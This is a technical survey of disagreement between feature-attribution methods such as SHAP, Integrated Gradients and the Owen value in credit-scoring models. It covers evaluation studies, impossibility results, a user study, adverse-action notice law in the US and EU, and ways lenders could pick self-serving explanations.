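| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| A linear and a tree model | 0.53 | 40% |
| A neural network and a tree model | 0.51 | 49% |
| A linear model and a neural network | 0.51 | 47% |

Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model drives the disagreement, because trees can represent interactions and a linear model can't. The figures for linear and tree models support this. The evidence is weaker for neural networks, since two networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with a different type of model.

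Another experiment used the same training data for both models in each pair. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. XGBoost uses no randomness at its default settings, so changing the seed most likely produced the same model twice. The perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence for Thackshanaramana's conclusion that randomness in training plays no part.

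The condition that the models agree is also loose. At a cutoff of one half, a model that gives an applicant a 55 percent risk of default agrees with one that gives her 95 percent. The two explanations would then divide very different totals. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression, so comparing a tree model with the logistic regression also means comparing results from different software. By default, TreeSHAP explains boosted trees in log-odds and random forests in probability, which could partly explain why their explanations agree less (about 0.60) than those of two boosted models (0.72).

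Results from credit models alone suggest more stability, at least at the top of the list. When Pratama and Tseng explained their five component models separately, pairs of models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78. Four of the five were boosted trees, so this fits the high agreement within a model type. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 models of credit card default. The rankings were consistent for some of the most and least important features but varied in the middle. The six least stable features had average ranks between 24 and 37, too low to appear among the few reasons a lender would give.

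When two models differ like this, both explanations can be correct, because each describes its own model. The difference still matters to someone who applies to more than one lender.

### Which differences survive a four-step check?

Sarpong and Commey propose a check for deciding whether two methods really disagree. First, both must explain the same model output, such as the probability of default, using the same features. Second, the researcher compares the baselines and the way each method fills in absent features. Third, the researcher measures each method's approximation error against a calculation with more samples or steps. The researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches.

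The table applies these conditions to the five main studies.

| Study | Same output | Same features | Same baseline and treatment of absent features | Enough computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same model, scale unclear | Yes | Same baseline | Exact calculation feasible for two methods, unclear for Integrated Gradients |
| Krishna and colleagues | Same model, scale unclear | Yes | No for LIME and simple gradients, unclear for the rest | Yes, after a convergence check |
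| Modarres and colleagues | Same network, but judged by another model's weights | Yes | Same kind of baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, not for LIME | Unclear |
| Pratama and Tseng | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Thackshanaramana | No, the models differ by design | Yes | Unclear | Exact for trees, sampled for logistic regression |

By this check, much of the reported disagreement is not evidence that a method misdescribes the model. Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, as do LIME and SHAP. Their lists still differ, so a lender that switched from SHAP to LIME might give applicants different reasons.

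Krishna and colleagues' comparison of KernelSHAP with Integrated Gradients comes closer to passing. They increased the amount of sampling until the explanations barely changed, which took 3,000 samples for KernelSHAP and 1,500 steps for Integrated Gradients. But they don't report the baseline or the output scale. For logistic regression, the two methods must agree exactly in log-odds when they share a baseline, so any difference would come from the set-up or the remaining sampling error. For the neural network, a difference could come from the methods themselves, but we can't tell without the baselines.

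In the 2018 study, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explained the same network with the same kind of baseline. Integrated Gradients identified all of the regression's top seven features and DeepLIFT identified six, a small difference that could be real.

Chen and colleagues' test comes closest to passing every step. All three methods used the same model, applicant and baseline, and ten features are few enough to compute Baseline Shapley and the Owen value exactly. The Integrated Gradients results might contain some numerical error. Two differences remain. The late-payment total is larger under the Owen value, and under the other two methods it falls when the applicant's record gets worse. The leading feature and the leading group stay the same.

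The check has no step for the partition, which can change the Owen value even when everything else matches. Sarpong and Commey also state elsewhere that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a path. Taken literally, this would rule out any informative disagreement between Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients, because the path is what distinguishes them.

None of these studies counts how often Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value give a declined applicant different main reasons when all three use the same baseline. Feng and colleagues matched the baselines for two of the methods, but only on simulated data. Counting this would take little computation on Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features.

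## Can any test show which method is right?

Showing which method to believe requires a standard outside the methods, because counting how often their main reasons differ would only measure disagreement. Researchers have looked for such a standard in the model's own behavior, simulated data, mathematical proof and the people who use explanations.

### Removing features and watching the score

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model's behavior. Most tests of faithfulness remove or replace an input and measure how much the model's output changes. If late payments are the main reason for a high risk score, replacing them with a harmless value should lower that score a lot. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses one such test, with results from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attributions fully match the model's responses.

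Two other common scores evaluate only the list of top features. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when we remove the listed features, and sufficiency measures how close the output stays to its original value when we keep only those features. The two scores can give conflicting results for the same applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds when they occur together and nothing when either occurs alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a list of two reasons would contain delinquency and inquiries.

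| Two reasons listed | Fall in log-odds when removed | Log-odds left when only these are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The second list is better by comprehensiveness and the first by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen between any two of three widely used scores. In their view, this is because the scores test different claims, not because of measurement error, so a lender has to decide what it is claiming with an explanation before it can check whether the claim is true.

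A tester also has to choose a baseline to replace removed features and decide which features to remove together. Either choice can determine the result before the test is run. The three-feature model, where late payments and the overdue amount formed one group and the credit score another, shows this. Each number below is the average squared difference between the attributions and the measured changes in the probability of default, so lower is better.

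| Test | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every set of one or two features with baseline values | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Replace only whole groups with baseline values | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nudge one feature at a time along the straight line, and add up the changes | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Each method scores best on the test built from its own comparisons. In the first row this is guaranteed, because Shapley values minimize this error among all attributions that satisfy completeness, provided the test weights the sets in a particular way. (With three features, the weights are equal.) Shanklin and colleagues find the same thing in the procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed for declined applications. Picking the reasons with the largest Baseline Shapley values is equivalent to maximizing a removal score with those weights, so the procedure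 would get the highest score whatever the model.

### Removal scores disagree on real tables

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the bank Capital One tested whether the various scores favor the same explanations in practice. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of five tabular datasets. They explained the models with KernelSHAP, Deep SHAP (a faster approximation for neural networks) and Integrated Gradients, using four kinds of baseline for each method. They also included random numbers as a minimum for comparison.

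They then ranked the explanations by three scores. PGI is the average change in the prediction when the tester disturbs the top k features. Ablation tracks how quickly the model's performance falls as the tester disturbs features in order of importance. Bottleneck distance measures how closely the overall shape of one set of explanations resembles the others, without disturbing any features. The three rankings showed little consensus.

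Barr and colleagues also ran a check that any usable score should pass. They started with correct explanations of a logistic regression and reassigned a growing share of them to the wrong records. Only the ablation score worsened steadily as that share grew. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the records were affected, and PGI did not consistently rise or fall.

The rankings also depend on the settings. For Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails, the baseline with the best PGI changed as k increased, at 12 features and again at 42. With one kind of random disturbance, the random numbers scored higher on PGI than Integrated Gradients with a median baseline. A lender that wanted to defend a particular method could probably find a score and a setting to support it.

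### Simulated data with a known formula

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that decides who defaults and can compare explanations with it. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, did this at Banco de España, Spain's central bank. They generated datasets resembling loan applications, set the importance of each feature, and trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict default. They then compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance.

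SHAP was generally more accurate, particularly for the boosted trees, but the results varied a lot with the dataset and the model. Their features were only weakly correlated, which they acknowledge is unlike real credit data. The rankings also covered whole datasets, so the study provides little evidence about the reasons one applicant would receive. Like Cickovic and Serafino's test, it compared explanations with the process that generated the data, which the trained model may not have learned correctly.

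In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated tables with 12 features, trained neural networks on them, and measured how strongly each feature's attributions correlated with its true effects across 1,000 individual test records. Correlation ignores a constant shift in the attributions, so two methods with different baselines could both score well. Integrated Gradients with the average record as its baseline scored well, as did methods that approximate Shapley values. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

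For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, that conclusion was close to guaranteed. The simulated formulas were additive, and on an additive model the two methods must agree once they share a baseline. Koenen and Wright note that they included no interactions or correlated features. A lender would most want to know the answer when those are present.

In their other, more revealing experiment, they made half of 20 features irrelevant and checked whether each method ranked the ten relevant ones at the top for each record. Plain gradients, which had failed the first test, were nearly perfect here for linear effects and for categories. Integrated Gradients with the average record as its baseline now did clearly worse than the Shapley approximations, which averaged over many baselines. One likely reason is that a feature at its average value gets no credit when the baseline is the average record,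 even if the formula uses that feature. Zero credit is correct for explaining how a record differs from the average one, but this test counts it as a mistake.

### A benchmark from May 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients on harder formulas, including some with interactions. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, built the benchmark to test his own new method. Each simulated dataset had 5,000 records and 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were irrelevant. The table gives the average rank correlation with the supposedly correct attributions and the share of attribution given to irrelevant features.

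| Formula | Rank correlation, SHAP | Rank correlation, Integrated Gradients | Credit to irrelevant features, SHAP | Credit to irrelevant features, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.56 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.40 | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Interactions | 0.47 | 0.43 | 49.6% | 52.6% |

SHAP performed better each time, and Katakam's method had the highest rank correlation on all three formulas. But SHAP compared each record with 200 others, while Integrated Gradients used only the average record, so their different baselines may explain the gap between them.

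The correct answers are also doubtful. For the second and third formulas, Katakam defined them as each feature's slope at the record times its distance from the average, ignoring signs. Koenen and Wright had already objected to using gradients as the standard for methods that divide up a prediction, and one of Katakam's own formulas shows why:

score = sin(x₀) + x₁²

For a record with x₀ = 1.5 and x₁ = 0.6, and a baseline of zero, the two terms contribute 1.00 and 0.36. The formula is additive, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give those numbers. Katakam's standard gives 0.11 and 0.72 before rescaling. Its value for x₀ is small because the sine curve is nearly flat at 1.5. By that standard, both methods would be wrong to rank x₀ first.

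Credit given to irrelevant features is also hard to interpret. On the second and third formulas, the networks classified all their training records correctly but only about 85 percent of new ones, which means they had memorized noise. Such networks may respond to irrelevant features, in which case a faithful explanation would have to give those features some credit.

Katakam also tested the methods on real records, including those of the 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. For each method, he replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly more with SHAP's ranking than with Integrated Gradients' on the credit data, but slightly less on census data.

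The credit test could not have separated good feature rankings from bad ones, because the network had hardly any predictive performance to lose. Before any features were removed, it was right for 77.4 percent of clients, while predicting that nobody defaults would be right for about 78 percent. Removing up to half the features left average accuracy at 75 to 77 percent under every method.

### What attributions provably cannot reveal

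*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how the model behaves near an applicant. Suppose the applicant uses 90 percent of her credit limit, the baseline is 20 percent, and utilization doesn't interact with any other feature. The model could have learned any of these three curves for utilization.

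| Effect of utilization on the log-odds | Attribution to utilization | Change in log-odds if she cuts utilization to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 20% to 90% | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Rises until 60%, then stays flat | +0.70 | 0 |
| Rises until 70%, then falls | +0.70 | +0.10 |

Every method that satisfies completeness and treats additive models one feature at a time attributes 0.70 to utilization in all three cases. Paying down her card would help under the first model, do nothing under the second and hurt under the third. The attribution is correct each time, but she can't tell from it which model she faces.

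The theorem generalizes this. It covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify, and so does the Owen value. Take any rule for deciding from the attributions whether the model behaves in one way or another near the applicant. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behavior that is present, and its specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent, both measured for the least favorable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

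specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof fixes the model's behavior near the applicant, then changes the model somewhere between her and the baseline until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near her can therefore have the same attribution. The proof requires a model flexible enough to be changed this way, as most neural networks are, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighborhood where the behavior is fixed.

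People often use attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome, or whether the model responds to small changes in the feature at all. The result applies to both uses. It doesn't show that the attributions divide the gap from the baseline incorrectly, and it gives no reason to prefer Baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients. It also doesn't apply to a logistic regression, because the slope is the same everywhere. If a lender constrains its model so that higher utilization never lowers the predicted risk, that rules out the third model in the table but not the second.

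Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not matter much for models people actually train. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and asked both questions about 20 records per dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

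Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. In the example above, one evaluation at 80 percent utilization distinguishes the three models. Guarantees for many features at once require more evaluations. They estimate that detecting whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 evaluations, assuming a limit on how steep the model can be. This test has a right answer, but it measures the model's response to a specific change, which is different from an attribution.

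### Do people decide better with one version?

If no calculation can show which method is right, perhaps the better explanation is the one that helps people most. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted tree model on each of five datasets: German Credit, HELOC, a maternal health dataset, census data on income, and real card transactions that might be fraudulent.

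Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons, then judged whether the case was a risk. They also rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. Versions were randomly assigned and blinded, and some cases came with no explanation.

The versions differ only in how they fill in absent features. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a correct decision, a "clear" rating or higher confidence. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

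| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Random values spread evenly over a range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from the data, drawn together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values from the data, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
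| An altered record that gets a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Records with model scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest figure, 1.19, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The model itself had a much stronger influence, since participants were far more likely to be wrong when its score was wrong. Explanations didn't reliably speed up decisions either, and filling in zeros made the typical review take about 16 percent longer.

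Confidence rose anyway, most of all with the conditional version, the altered records and the averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely on a model too much. It also means that analysts' greater confidence in their decisions isn't a good reason for a lender to choose a method.

Clarity does not seem to depend on realism, since the clearest version drew each absent feature separately, which ignores all the relationships between features and creates more impossible borrowers than the ordinary marginal version. Participants found the explanations confusing when a case was compared with records in a chosen range of scores, as a lender might do with approved borrowers.

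Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the versions' feature rankings. The two versions that draw from the data without matching records agreed with each other, but the conditional version and the zero baseline differed from them. Removal scores did not predict what people liked. The zero baseline had the best score on a deletion test but the worst clarity rating. Across individual cases, none of the usual scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence.

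A weakness of the study is that its explanations came from neural networks, which the researchers trained to approximate all eight versions equally fast. The networks found the correct top feature about 90 percent of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63 percent for the conditional version and 53 percent for the altered records. The last two versions raised confidence the most, so participants were partly trusting approximation errors.

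The study did not include Integrated Gradients or the Owen value, so it can't rank the three methods. Its participants were judging cases, and for all but one dataset, few said they knew the subject. A declined applicant reading a notice has a different task and might find different explanations clear.

### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

Another response is to remove the disagreement instead of choosing one method. The simplest way is to average the methods' results. In the three-feature case, averaging Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value gives 0.72 each to late payments and the overdue amount, and −0.44 to the credit score.

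The three methods' attributions to the credit score, −0.33, −1.00 and 0.00, are exact values of different quantities, so their average, −0.44, doesn't measure any of them. Averaging works well when several estimates of the same quantity have random errors. For example, a lender that computes Baseline Shapley by sampling can reduce its error by averaging several runs.

The average also depends on which methods are included. Koenen and Wright note that DeepLIFT tends to behave very much like Integrated Gradients in practice. If the lender added DeepLIFT and it gave the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, the average attribution for credit score would move from −0.44 to −0.58, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Choosing the explanation closest to all the others has the same problem. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the candidates are poor, this rule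 will probably select a poor one, and with only two candidates it can't choose between them.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) proposed changing the model instead. During training, they penalized the model both for wrong predictions and for differences between two methods' attributions. This increased agreement on new records, including between methods that weren't part of the penalty, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

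The penalty could be a sensible way to get a simpler model. If it removes interactions, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients will agree, as explained earlier, and applicants will get more consistent reasons. But agreement on the new model doesn't show which method was right about the old one. A lender that wants an additive model can also train one directly and know why the methods agree.

Katakam calls agreement between methods a circular test, because it favors methods that resemble each other. Methods can also agree because they share a bad assumption. For example, all three methods counted the invented applicant's low income in her favor when the baseline was all zeros.

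## What does the choice change for a declined applicant?

A declined applicant in the United States normally receives a letter with a few reasons, which lenders call reason codes, such as "number of inquiries" or "number of collections". She doesn't see the attributions. Because the list is so short, many differences between attribution methods don't change the letter, but some do.

### From attributions to a list of reasons

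A lender that uses attributions compares the applicant with a baseline, merges columns that describe the same thing, drops the contributions in her favor, and names the few largest that remain. Merging columns can matter more than the choice of attribution method. Suppose another hypothetical lender's model is additive in log-odds, and seven columns count against an applicant.

| Column | Attribution | Rank by column | Rank after merging |
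|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| Monthly income | 0.45 | 4 | 5 |
| Payments 30 to 59 days late | 0.40 | 5 | 1 (1.05 together) |
| Payments 60 to 89 days late | 0.35 | 6 | 1 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0.30 | 7 | 1 |

If the lender chooses reasons column by column, a letter with four reasons would not mention late payments. If the lender merges the three late-payment columns, late payments come first and income drops off the list. With an additive model and a fixed baseline, Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value all give these numbers, so switching between them would not have changed the letter.

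For the declined applicant in Nair and colleagues' simulated data, merging the three past-due measures would shorten the letter from four reasons to two, the merged group and the age of the credit file. The separate past-due columns added up to 4.55 in log-odds and the merged group got 4.48, so nearly all of the change came from adding the columns together.

The lender also has to describe a merged group in words. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low credit limit. An applicant would respond differently to each.

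### What US law requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, people who are refused credit are entitled to specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the "principal reasons" or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement to amendments passed in 1976 and say it is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

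The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this section, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that might puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

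The letter can therefore omit the size and direction of each attribution. In the three-feature case, Baseline Shapley gave late payments 0.67 and Integrated Gradients gave them 1.00, but a letter based on either would name the same two past-due features.

Attributions also explain only decisions that come from the score. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to name the bankruptcy as a reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then turns her down, the reasons have to come from the employee's review.

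If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, protects only consumers but extends to decisions about jobs and insurance.

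### The law does not name an attribution method

The CFPB does not require a particular method of selecting reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or just above the passing minimum. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

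On an additive scorecard, both comparisons are marginal Shapley values with the chosen group of applicants as the background data, but they can still disagree. The table applies them to the original invented lender's first model, with made-up averages for the people who narrowly passed.

| Comparison group | Late payments | Utilization | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (averages 0.4, 0.50, $5,000, 40) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
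| Applicants who narrowly passed (averages 1.9, 0.80, $3,300, 32) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A letter with one reason would list late payments in the first case and utilization in the second, and both letters would follow the commentary. A letter with four reasons would list the same four fields in both cases, although few real models have only four fields.

The CFPB's examples assume that each factor has its own score. In a model with interactions, a factor has no such score until the lender chooses how to divide the interactions among the factors, so the examples don't show whether to use Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients or the Owen value. The commentary requires the reasons a lender gives to relate only to factors it actually scored, which counts against conditional Shapley values because they can credit a field that the model never uses.

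### Guidance that US regulators have withdrawn or replaced

Older articles on this subject often cite two CFPB circulars that the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that a lender may rely on the sample checklist of reasons only if the reasons it chooses are specific and were the principal ones.

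The underlying duties remain. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official commentary. They add that a final rule from April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results alone, but kept the notice requirements. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

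Bank regulators have also replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to check a model's design. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers machine learning models such as those used for credit scoring, but not generative or agentic AI. It sets no enforceable standards, so a bank can't rely on it to decide between attribution methods.

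In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets criticized the OCC's AI framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

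### What applicants can ask for in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation would be enough.

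Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classifies most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Neither the ruling nor Article 86 prescribes an attribution method.

The court's requirement to explain how the firm used the data seems to go further than the US commentary, so a bare list of factors that can be acceptable in the United States might not be in Europe. If a European lender has to describe the direction or strength of each factor's effect, the applicant's explanation could reflect differences between attribution methods that a US letter would not show.

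SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling will help applicants much, partly because researchers in Germany found that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. For example, under completeness, attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score even when the applicant's score is mistaken.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Long before lenders considered Shapley values, they produced reason codes by subtracting an applicant's points for each scorecard field from the highest available and naming the fields with the largest losses. This is the same as using the best possible value of every field as the baseline. With that baseline, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both reproduce the points lost exactly on an additive scorecard.

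A neural network has no fixed weight for each field, so Integrated Gradients extends the points-lost calculation by using the model's average slope for that field along the line from the best record to the applicant's. On a scorecard, both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley reduce to points lost, which lenders already know how to explain, so the resemblance is no reason to prefer either one.

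In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared several ways of producing reason codes at the credit bureau Equifax. They presented the work in 2021, so it provides little evidence about current models. They illustrate the choice of baseline with a consumer who scores 600. If the baseline is the average score of 675, her SHAP values add up to −75 and some may be positive. If it is the maximum score of 850, they add up to −250 and, in a suitably constrained model, all are negative.

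They prefer the maximum, arguing that comparing an applicant with the average makes it difficult or impossible to say why the lender refused her. They also reject any explanation that uses other consumers' data. This is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's commentary, because both of its examples compare the applicant with averages for other people.

The researchers' most striking figures compare different models, so they don't measure disagreement between attribution methods. When they used a logistic regression in place of a neural network, the reason codes differed for 95 percent of consumers. When they compared an unconstrained network with Equifax's own product, which makes each field push the score in only one direction, 99.79 percent of the codes differed in order or content. A change in order alone counted as a mismatch, and the researchers had a commercial interest in the result.

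Their individual cases are more convincing. For one consumer, the unconstrained network's leading reason was that 98 percent of an installment loan was unpaid. But the network gave higher scores for higher balances, so paying off the loan, a sensible response, could have lowered her score. McBurnett and colleagues conclude that how a lender builds its model matters more than how it explains it. Nair and colleagues also want models to respond in the expected direction.

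Nair and colleagues also want a model's response to be continuous. They argue that if it changes in steps, two almost identical applicants on opposite sides of a step can get different decisions, and they see no way to justify that to the declined applicant. This objection applies to classical scorecards and tree ensembles, although they concede that the steps in an ensemble of many trees may be small.

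Shanklin and colleagues note that the research organization FinRegLab has tested commercial tools for producing these reasons, using different criteria from theirs.

### Why the main reason may not be the best route to approval

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still not tell the applicant what to do next. Nair and colleagues' data include an applicant with a default probability of 29.4 percent, just above the 25 percent cutoff. The main reason was a short credit history, which only time can change and which accounted for about 60 percent of the gap from the baseline. The next reason was three credit inquiries in the past year, which added 1.01 to the log-odds.

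The applicant's log-odds were only 0.22 above the cutoff. They rose almost linearly with the number of inquiries, so one fewer inquiry would probably have brought her below it. The explanation doesn't show this because it accounts for the gap of 3.24 between her log-odds and those of a borrower with a 1.6 percent default probability. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline closer to the cutoff, partly because an applicant needs to know where her application fell short of qualifying.

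Even with a sensible baseline, interactions between features can make the main reasons for a decline differ from the best route to approval. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant's short credit history and high utilization raise her log-odds only when they occur together. Suppose her log-odds must fall by 3.5 for approval.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes | Enough for approval? |
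|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 3.0 | No |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| High utilization | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

Her application would still be declined if she corrected only one of the two reasons in her letter, delinquency or inquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilization, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Merging credit history with utilization would rank the pair first, with an attribution of 4.0, but few lenders would treat them as one characteristic.

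Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then assign zero effect to each factor, although together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose this ranking as a replacement for Baseline Shapley, but they argue that a lender using Baseline Shapley has to justify using each factor's share of the gap to choose which reasons an applicant sees.

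### How a lender could choose a convenient answer

If several explanations are defensible, a lender could pick the one that suits it best, and that explanation could still be technically correct. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to do this without changing the model or its data. The lender could switch to another explanation method, change the settings of the current one, or, if the method involves random sampling, rerun it until it produces an explanation the lender prefers.

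Their main evidence concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have reversed a decision. For one declined applicant in a public Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed one field and another changed all 14. They argue that attributions carry the same risk.

Their example is a bank that favors one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a declined applicant that she would have received the loan with twice the income, rather than that she would have received it if she belonged to the favored group. Both statements could be true, but only the second would give her grounds to complain. A lender could also want to avoid blame for a poor model or steer customers toward explanations that earn it more.

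With attributions, a lender could hide its use of age by always setting the baseline age to the applicant's own. Grouping can also hide a factor. In one of the Equifax models, a leading reason combined the consumer's age with the age of her oldest contract. A lender could describe that combination as "credit history" and leave the consumer's age out of the letter.

A lender could also build the model to hide its bias. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which a biased model kept making biased predictions while its SHAP and LIME explanations looked harmless. Methods that test impossible records can be fooled this way, because a model can make unbiased predictions on those records while its predictions for real applicants remain biased.

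US law limits this freedom by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason, but when features interact in the model, the attribution method helps determine which reasons count as principal. An auditor who checks only whether the letter matches the lender's attributions would therefore miss the problem. Goethals and colleagues show what a lender could do but give no evidence that any lender has done it.

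### Proposed remedies

Shanklin and colleagues propose that anyone who evaluates an explanation should publish what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons they used to test that claim, and why those choices fit the explanation's purpose. An auditor could then challenge the baseline or the treatment of interactions. Publishing these details would not prevent self-serving choices, but it would make them harder to hide. It would also let the auditor see which choice caused an honest disagreement.

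Another proposal is to give applicants more than one explanation. Goethals and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can help loan applicants. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be useful, and an applicant might not know how to interpret two lists with different main reasons.

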